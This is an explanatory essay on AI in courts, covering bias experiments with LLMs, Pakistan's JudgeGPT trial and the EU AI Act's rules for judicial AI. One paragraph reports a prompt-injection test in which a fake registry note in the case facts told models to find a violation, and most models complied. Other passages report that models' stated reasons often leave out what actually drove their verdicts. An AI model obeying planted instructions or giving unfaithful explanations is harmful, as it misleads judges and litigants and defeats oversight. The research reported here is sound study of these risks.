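| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 |
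| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but with Llama 3.3 the gap was just as large without the names. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, which may have indicated a mother even when the text said "Parent2". The last column could therefore also understate the effect of gender.

Claude Haiku 4.5's result may contain an error. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, the model supposedly gave her 67 percent of their time on average, compared with 3 percent for Parent2. When she had been violent toward her husband, her share was 68 percent, compared with 30 percent for Parent2. If the program recorded the other parent's share by mistake, Eve's true share in the second case would be 32 percent, close to everyone else's. This is hard to check because the researchers kept few of the full answers.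 They also did not test for statistical significance, and they describe the results as preliminary.

If the models do favor mothers, this could reflect court practice or wider assumptions about parenting. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6 percent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 percent in 2024. A father who consults a chatbot before deciding whether to seek custody could give up because of a pattern that is becoming less common.

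### Do the written reasons show what drove the answer?

Research outside law suggests that a model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer, so bias in a ruling could be hard to detect from the model's stated reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models used a hidden hint to answer a question and then gave an explanation that omitted the hint. Models that reason step by step also seldom mentioned such hints.

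In one variation of the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The defendant's character now had a significant effect. They report that GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the human judges had done. Neither GPT-4o's explanations nor the human judges' mentioned sympathy, so a reader could not have detected its influence from any single opinion.

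*Cited but Not Consulted* tests more directly whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. The researchers told seven openly available models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then changed the authority and kept the facts the same. In one set of 30 Strasbourg cases, they asked whether the state had violated Article 8, on private life, and then asked the same about Article 3, on inhuman treatment. The verdict changed in 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23 percent of verdicts. JudiFair's inconsistency measure needs this kind of baseline.

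The verdicts therefore depended partly on the article. Even a faithful model would not change its verdict whenever the article changed, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither, so the researchers also examined cases where the court reached different answers for the two articles.

For US precedents, replacing the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" changed the models' answers at most 22 percent of the time. The surrounding text and the five possible answers stayed the same, so a careful lawyer might also have kept the same answer, which makes this weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it appears.

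A model that keeps returning to a legal rule in its reasons does not necessarily depend on it more. The researchers also used each model's internal calculations to estimate when it had settled on a verdict. Qwen3 14B mentioned the relevant article again after that point in 70 percent of the Strasbourg cases, but changing the article altered its verdict in only 31 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 33 and 59 percent.

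A hidden instruction had a stronger effect than the law. When the researchers added to the facts a fake registry note with an instruction to find a violation, five of the seven models did so in 73 to 96 percent of cases. The models would have found a violation in some of those cases without the note, but a party who can insert text into a court file could still influence the verdict. All seven models were small by current standards, and the samples were also small, so these figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

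In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that telling a model to disregard a defendant's sex or race failed to remove bias and sometimes made it worse. Letting the model consult a copy of itself that had not seen this information led to fairer decisions.

A court could use the same idea to check a draft sentence, much as researchers can swap the names in a bail case. The court would need to run both the original and the edited text several times to rule out random variation.

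## An AI assistant for Pakistan's trial judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build an LLM assistant called JudgeGPT, then tested it with working judges in a randomized experiment and studied what happened in their courts. Most tests of LLMs as judges instead give a model an edited case and study its ruling. Researchers in Wisconsin had also run a randomized experiment with a pretrial score, but an assistant that can research, draft and suggest a ruling has many more ways to influence a decision.

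Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. The average judge in the experiment decided about 115 cases a month.

### How JudgeGPT works

JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and a searchable collection of 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes. It answers a question in four steps:

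1. The program turns the judge's question into search terms.
2. A keyword search picks the ten best-matching passages, each about 1,000 word pieces long.
3. The program adds these passages to the question, along with a hidden instruction to cite only the cases provided.
4. The model writes an answer with footnotes that open the passages.

This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented citations less likely and easier to catch. The answer can still be wrong because a keyword search may miss an important case that uses different words, or the model may misread a case that the search finds.

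### Three groups of judges

The experiment covered 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. One group received JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six evening lectures and practical assignments on using the tool and checking its answers. A second group received the tool with a generic course on technology and law. The control group took only the generic course.

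| | Tool and targeted training | Tool and generic training | Generic training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Start | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Nearly 60 | About 20 | None |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | More than 200 | Fewer than 50 | None |

Judges with targeted training sent about four times as many prompts as those with generic training. Some of this difference may be because the early volunteers, who all received targeted training, were keener on AI than the judges who signed up later. According to an earlier analysis plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers randomly chose 487 of them to start in March and scheduled the other 492 for September.

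The 580 judges who started in February 2025 offer a cleaner comparison. Among them, the tool with targeted training raised the share who said they often used generative AI by about 8 percentage points over the control group, compared with 14 points in the full sample. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant. Use of JudgeGPT also fell, from 692 people in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 registered users in May 2026.

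### More cases resolved, but measured by district

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore tested whether districts resolved more cases in 2024 if a larger share of their judges had received the tool and targeted training that March. They estimated

cases resolved = usual level for the district + national change that year + β × share of judges treated,

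with further adjustments for the number of judges and vacancies. β was 9,239. In the median district, 20 percent of the judges had received the tool, so the estimated gain was 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 cases a year. That is 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200.

This estimate is less certain than you might expect from an experiment with 1,559 judges. The random draw decided which volunteers started first but not how many volunteered in each district. A district with many volunteers might also have had a senior judge who was already pushing to clear the backlog. The share of treated judges was not significantly related to districts' earlier characteristics, which is reassuring, but the researchers did not adjust for the number of volunteers. Another source of uncertainty is that the second group of 492 judges received the tool in September, before the year ended.

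Other things were clearly changing in the courts. Courts nationwide closed almost 5 million cases in 2024, up by half from 3.3 million in 2023. If JudgeGPT had led every district to close 1,848 more cases, it would explain only about 13 percent of that increase.

The implied effect on each judge is also surprisingly large. An average district has about 20 judges, so a β of 9,239 implies that each treated judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, or nine a week. These judges sent about five prompts a week, so each prompt would have to help resolve almost two more cases. That seems unlikely, although the course may have improved their work in other ways.

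There may also be an error in the data. The paper's summary table lists a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, but a share can't exceed 1. If the same value entered the main calculation, a few districts could have driven the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. It was also positive when they used the logarithm of the number of treated judges, though that estimate was only marginally significant with all adjustments. The evidence that courts resolved more cases is encouraging, but the 6.3 percent figure is uncertain.

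### Appeals and writing quality

A judge can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly. To check for this, Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals to other judges within the district courts. At median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of an increase. Rulings by higher courts will take years to arrive. A low appeal rate doesn't prove that decisions are fair, since a litigant who can't afford a lawyer may not appeal a bad decision.

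The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted as coursework. Mehmood considered it infeasible to have legal experts evaluate so many, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The researchers instead used GPT-5-mini to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without information about which was which. It chose the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had the tool and targeted training, and 42 percent for the control group. The opinions' length and readability hardly changed.

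The difference in quality is only marginally significant, and GPT-5-mini may also favor prose that another LLM has polished. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs and agreed with its choice 71 percent of the time, excluding ties. They agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so the measure is about as reliable as a second lawyer. That is not very reliable, since random choices would agree half the time.

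### Measuring bias in the language of opinions

GPT-5-mini also scored 4,252 opinions for two kinds of bias, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Gender bias meant reasoning against women or support for conservative gender norms. Pro-Muslim bias meant invoking Islamic legal or moral authority more than the case required. The researchers instructed the model to cite specific language and not to count the routine application of Islamic family law as bias. They then averaged the scores of each judge's later opinions and compared the groups.

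The table shows the results for the tool with targeted training. The ranges follow from the published standard errors.

| | Average score in the control group | Estimated change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 0.261 | +0.009 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias | 0.415 | −0.030 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

Both estimates are close to zero, but the ranges are wide. The gender bias score could have risen by about 60 percent or fallen by about half without the study detecting it. Averaging over all opinions makes a change harder to detect, because gender was relevant in only about 39 percent of them. If JudgeGPT had raised the score by 0.2 in those opinions and left the rest unchanged, the average would have risen by 0.08, well within the range.

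The bias scores are also uncertain. The lawyers checked the quality comparisons, but Mehmood and colleagues report no similar check of the bias scores. Judges may have submitted opinions they were proud of and left out the ones most likely to contain prejudiced remarks. In addition, 55 percent of the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. If AI tools in general changed judges' language, comparing this group with the judges who had JudgeGPT could miss much of the effect.

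The most serious limitation is that the measure covers only language. Suppose a judge awards a divorced mother too little support for her children and writes that a good wife would have stayed with her husband. If JudgeGPT replaces that sentence with "having considered the circumstances of both parties", the bias score improves even though the prejudice is only hidden and the mother receives the same amount.

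JudgeGPT's suggestions could lead judges to refuse bail more often to poor defendants, even if every refusal cited the correct statute in polite language. The paper's conclusion reports no evidence of increased bias "in the case outcomes or judicial language", but the bias tests it reports did not compare who won, who got bail, how long sentences were or how much money courts awarded. The number of resolved cases doesn't show whether outcomes were biased either, because convictions and acquittals are counted the same way. The registered plan did not include bias among its outcomes, which may explain why nobody collected the necessary data.

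### What judges asked for

The chat logs show how JudgeGPT could affect outcomes. An LLM classified the judges' conversations from their prompts alone. The table shows each category's average share across 805 judges, with examples based on real requests.

| Request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the law | 40% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a new family suit? |
| Improve a text | 17% | Fix the grammar in this order |
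| Write a new text | 15% | Rewrite the order to follow a particular precedent |
| Find statutes or cases | 12% | Find a judgment about property whose location is disputed |
| Help decide a case | 8% | Which of two brothers should win a dispute over their father's business? |
| Other | 9% | Summaries, translations, criticism and personal questions |

Targeted training led judges to ask for more help with wording and summaries and to ask fewer general legal questions. The course had warned that AI was prone to inventing answers to such questions.

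A separate classification measured how much of the work judges handed over. In about 18 percent of conversations, they asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to treat the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most conversations. But if the same share applies to all of the roughly 135,000 conversations people held with JudgeGPT by May 2026, judges handed over these tasks about 24,000 times.

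Asking for help with wording is safer than asking who should win. A judge who wants help with wording has already decided the case and can compare the new text with the old, so she has a good chance of noticing if an edit changes the meaning. When she asks who should win, she has no decision of her own to compare with the suggestion, and it may shape how she reads the evidence. The biases that researchers have found in LLMs, such as harsher sentences for some kinds of defendants, can then directly affect her decision.

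Drafting falls between the two. A judge may decide to dismiss a claim and ask JudgeGPT to write the reasons. The decision is hers, but the reasons come from a model that wasn't used to reach it. Writing them herself might have exposed a weakness in the decision and changed her mind. If the model's draft reads smoothly, she may never notice that weakness.

### What litigants and appeal courts can see

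A judge using JudgeGPT can check its sources through the footnotes, but a litigant normally sees only the signed judgment, which may cite a precedent without revealing that JudgeGPT found it. The judgment also need not show which other passages the search returned, what the judge asked, or whether the model recommended the result. An appeal court can check whether the cited precedent supports the decision, but without the chat history it can't tell whether the judge reached her view before or after seeing a suggestion.

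Judge Muhammad Amir Munir had already compiled his own order when he asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a juvenile could get bail, according to Dawn's *What judge’s experiment with GPT4 tells us about applications for AI*. ChatGPT's answer therefore could not have shaped that order. The public knows this only because his experiment became news.

Software that detects AI-written text is a poor substitute for a record of how judges used AI. The researchers' detection software classified about 15 percent of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The share was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who had the tool and targeted training. Such software might flag an opinion in which a judge asked only for better grammar, but it would miss a case in which she asked who should win and then wrote the opinion herself.

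Guidelines on the Balochistan High Court's website require judges to record independent reasoning when they use AI. An appeal court can then review that reasoning, but a judge could ask the model to write it too. The Pakistani think tank IPRI (2025) wants annual audits and a public registry of court AI tools. Litigants could use the registry to see which tools a court has, but not what a judge asked about their case.

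The most useful record would be a log, kept with the case file, of the judge's requests, the passages retrieved, the model's answers and each draft. JudgeGPT already stores chat histories, so much of this is technically easy. But judges need room to explore ideas they later reject, and some might switch to a private chatbot to avoid leaving a record. A court could limit this risk by keeping the full log sealed unless an appeal judge needed it, but still tell both parties whenever the tool had suggested an outcome or written reasons.

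A complete log could show that a judge stated her conclusion before asking for a draft, or that she adopted the model's recommendation within a minute. Readers can't distinguish these cases from her signed reasons alone. However, even a complete log could not prove why she decided as she did.

### How to test for unequal outcomes

A follow-up study would need the result of each case, the judge who decided it, and the parties' sex, religion and other relevant characteristics. It should record bail, sentences, awards and waiting times separately, because a tool could leave conviction rates unchanged and still lengthen one group's sentences. Researchers could infer some characteristics from names, as Ash, Asher and colleagues did in India, although this introduces errors.

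Random assignment would let them measure the tool's effect without knowing the right answer in any case. Suppose judges without the tool grant 54 percent of men's claims and 50 percent of women's, while judges with it grant 58 and 50 percent. If the two sets of judges receive similar cases, the effect on the gap is

(58 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 4 percentage points.

The original four-point gap might have a lawful explanation, such as different kinds of claims. Apart from chance variation, the extra four points would come from the tool, and they would be visible even if every opinion used neutral language.

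The best period to study may be March to August 2024, when 487 randomly chosen judges had JudgeGPT and the other 492 were still waiting. At 115 cases a month each, all these judges together would have decided about 675,000 cases. Detecting a two-percentage-point change in the gap between men's and women's success rates would take about 78,000 cases under ideal conditions, with equal numbers of men and women and success rates near 50 percent. In practice it would take more, because some groups appear in few cases and each judge's decisions tend to be similar. The same data would show how many cases each judge resolved, which would avoid the problems with the district figures. But Pakistan does not systematically digitize lower-court judgments, so someone would have to collect many of the results from court registers.

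Researchers could test which kind of help causes a difference by switching off answers to "who should win?" for a random half of users while leaving help with wording available. They could also run a counterfactual test on the stored requests for help with a decision, changing only the party's name or sex.

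## What the law requires of AI in courts

A judge in Pakistan can ask JudgeGPT who should win a case without telling the parties. From December 2027, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require courts that start using such a tool to tell people that AI assists with decisions about them. The Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems.

### Which court uses are high-risk

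Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court, but not purely administrative tasks. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives anonymizing judgments as an example of such a task. The recital also allows AI to support judges but not to replace them.

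A provider, usually the company that develops a system, can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk and does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it
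- prepare for an assessment

No exemption is available for a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their behavior.

The table draws on worked examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasons or decision from the case file | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from templates | High-risk |
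| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Searches a database by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Searches and summarizes a public case-law database in ordinary language | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit them |
| Corrects the style of a judge's draft without changing its content | Exempt: improves completed work |
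| Lists factual questions that a finished draft overlooks, without suggesting answers | Exempt: improves completed work |
| Transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload | Not high-risk |

A drafting aid is therefore high-risk if it writes the reasons and exempt if it only corrects the grammar. But the Commission assesses a system's functions together, so JudgeGPT would be high-risk even though judges often used it only to improve their wording.

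Similar-case search is harder to classify. A judge might type "tenant evicted without written notice after paying late" into a public database. This is an ordinary-language search, but the query also summarizes the facts of her case. The classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do, so two providers of nearly identical software could face different duties if they describe it differently.

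The Commission gives no example of a sentence predictor. A tool that uses the facts of a theft to suggest a nine-month sentence helps the judge apply the law to those facts, so it should count as high-risk. Software that checks a sentence the judge has already chosen, like the Chinese tools that warn of unusual rulings, is harder to classify. Its provider could claim the exemption for detecting departures from earlier patterns, as could the provider of a review scheme like Laqueur and Copus's.

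A risk score like COMPAS predicts a person's behavior, so its provider could not use the exemptions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has also banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Point 8(a) does not cover a tool that predicts judgments if it is intended only for lawyers or the public.

These classifications are not final. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Providers first assess their own systems, and they must document any exemption they claim and register the system in an EU database. A 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the register, so the public will see which exemption a provider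 claims but not its reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

### What providers and courts must do

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. It does not name a fairness measure, so a provider could report that a model satisfies equalized odds even if it perfectly copies the decisions of a prejudiced court. The data must also be as free of errors as possible, but when the label is a court decision, a provider can check only whether someone recorded "dismissed" correctly, not whether the court should have dismissed the claim.

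Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must tell the court how accurate the system is, what risks it carries and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to require some similar warnings itself in *Loomis*.

Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that people can oversee it. A judge must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or override its output. Being able to oversee a system doesn't ensure that people do it well, as Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides shows.

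The court also has duties as the "deployer", the organization that uses the system. It must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, inform the people concerned, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Many appeals take longer than that, so a court that keeps logs for only the minimum period could delete the evidence before an appeal judge asks for it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A written judgment usually gives the main elements but rarely explains the system's role. It may be hard to show that a decision was "based on" the output, because a judge could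 say she would have reached the same result without the system, as the trial judge in *Loomis* did.

### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these requirements.

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026, with the complication below |
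| Duties on high-risk court systems under Articles 8 to 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so the article appears to keep the Act's general starting date. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies court AI systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A litigant who asked for an explanation before then would face the argument that no court AI system was yet legally high-risk.

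The 2030 date also gives courts a reason to buy early. If a provider puts a drafting tool on the market in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, courts could use it for almost three years before it had to comply. The delay would also cover new copies of the same model.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

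### What counts as a sufficient explanation

The best legal guide so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

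She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

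The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, even if its system was complicated. The explanation had to be clear enough for the customer to understand which of her data the company had used and how, so that she could contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not readily understand either.

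The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The short risk table that Wang and colleagues built in Broward County shows how this could work. A 25-year-old could learn that a theft charge from two years ago raised his estimated chance of a new charge from 27 to 50 percent. He could understand and check this explanation, and challenge the theft charge if it belongs to someone else.

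Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. Unlike in *Loomis*, someone independent of the company will therefore see the formula, even if the person does not.

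The ruling does not apply directly to most court uses of AI. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Criminal courts process personal data under a separate directive, whose right of access does not expressly include information about the logic behind a decision. The Court of Justice could still use the same standard to interpret Article 86, which also requires meaningful explanations and covers decisions that a human makes with AI.

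### Highlighted words and written reasons

The Court's phrase "actually applied" resembles what researchers call faithfulness. An explanation must also be intelligible, so a faithful one that only an engineer can follow would fail. Common explanation methods usually meet one requirement better than the other.

Suppose a sentence predictor suggests 12 months and highlights "knife", "unemployed" and "second offense". The defendant learns which words may have counted, but not whether "unemployed" raised or lowered the suggestion. If the court removes that word and the suggestion falls to 10 months, he learns something much closer to what the Court described. He also has an argument for appeal, since unemployment may be an unlawful reason for a longer sentence. The test could still miss part of the effect of unemployment if another detail, such as his benefit payments, acts as a proxy for it.

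An LLM's written reasons are easier to understand, but the experiments in *Cited but Not Consulted* suggest that they may not describe what produced the answer. They are weak evidence of the procedure actually applied unless the court tests them by changing the facts they cite.

Even a faithful and intelligible explanation of the model would not replace the judge's legal reasons for the sentence.

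### Audits need data that judgments leave out

Bias checks under Article 10 are hard to carry out because courts often anonymize published judgments and record few protected attributes. Researchers therefore had to search Swiss and Strasbourg cases for clues to people's characteristics. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection* notes that several member states already use AI to conceal identifying details, and that courts must balance public access to decisions against the rights of parties and witnesses.

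Anonymization protects people's privacy, but a model can still discriminate through proxies such as the name of a refugee center. Without a reliable record of ethnicity, an auditor cannot reliably compare outcomes between ethnic groups.

Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in July 2026, addresses part of this problem. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to those providers, and the Omnibus extended it to courts and other deployers, and to providers of other AI systems. Anyone using this permission must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias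 or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

This permission does not help when nobody recorded the information. A court that never asks about religion would have to survey litigants or infer religion from names, which introduces errors and creates new sensitive data. The article also does little to help independent researchers, who have carried out nearly all the fairness tests of court AI. They are usually neither providers nor deployers, so they need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's provisions on research, and a court willing to share its files.

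A court could run the comparison itself and publish only totals for large groups. For example, it could report how often judges followed a suggested sentence for Swiss and foreign defendants convicted of similar thefts. Outside researchers could then examine the results without seeing anyone's file, though they would have to trust how the court classified the cases.

### Rules in other countries

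A 2019 French law prohibits reusing the identities of judges and court registry staff to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The ban can protect judges from personal attacks and make it harder for lawyers to seek out favorable judges. But it also threatens research that compares named judges, the method Ash, Asher and colleagues used in India to test whether judges favor defendants of their own religion. A model that leaves out judges' identities could still find unusual decisions, but nobody could use it to show that one judge was responsible for many of them.

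Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted a broader set of rules in March 2025. Its Resolution 615 bars courts from basing decisions on systems that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behavior, which would exclude a score like COMPAS from a judge's reasons. The resolution is more permissive than the EU about drafting with AI, which it treats as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and finalizes the text. Judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically, so an auditor can learn of it even if the litigant is never told.

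Quebec's 2026 guidelines bar the use of AI for judicial reasoning as well as for decisions. A judge who has decided to dismiss a claim therefore may not ask a model to supply the reasons, which a ban on automated decisions alone would not prevent.

In India, a 2025 Kerala High Court policy prohibits district judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments and requires courts to record each use of AI tools. Indian courts issued further rules in 2026.

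US federal rulemakers have focused on evidence that parties present. In August 2025 they published a proposed Rule 707, which would require AI output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The proposal has stalled. Even if it took effect, it would not cover risk scores at sentencing or bail hearings, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply there.

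### Banning AI decisions or supervising AI advice

None of these rules allows a court to delegate its judgments to a machine. *Recital 61* requires a human decision, and China's Supreme People's Court likewise limits AI to assisting judges. Bex and Prakken argue that most legal procedure aims at justice in the individual case, which supports this limit.

Supporters of supervised use usually want to keep the judge. Laqueur and Copus want models to find decisions that deserve a second look, and Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT to help judges with heavy caseloads. Supporters can point out that human judges are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and that delay also harms litigants. A strict ban might also lead judges to use private chatbots, leaving the court with no log of that use.

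The dispute is therefore mostly about advice that a judge sees before she decides. Her signature on the decision does not show that she considered the case independently, and the evidence from bail courts gives little reason to assume that she will correct the system's mistakes. Medvedeva and McBride also oppose using a predictor to check a decision that a judge has already proposed.

A workable compromise would be to require the judge to record a provisional decision and her main reasons before she sees any recommendation. The system could then point out an overlooked fact or an unusual sentence. The judge would still get much of the benefit of a second opinion, and an appeal court could check the log to see whether it changed her mind. This would take more of her time than asking for a finished draft, which is a serious drawback in a court with thousands of pending cases.
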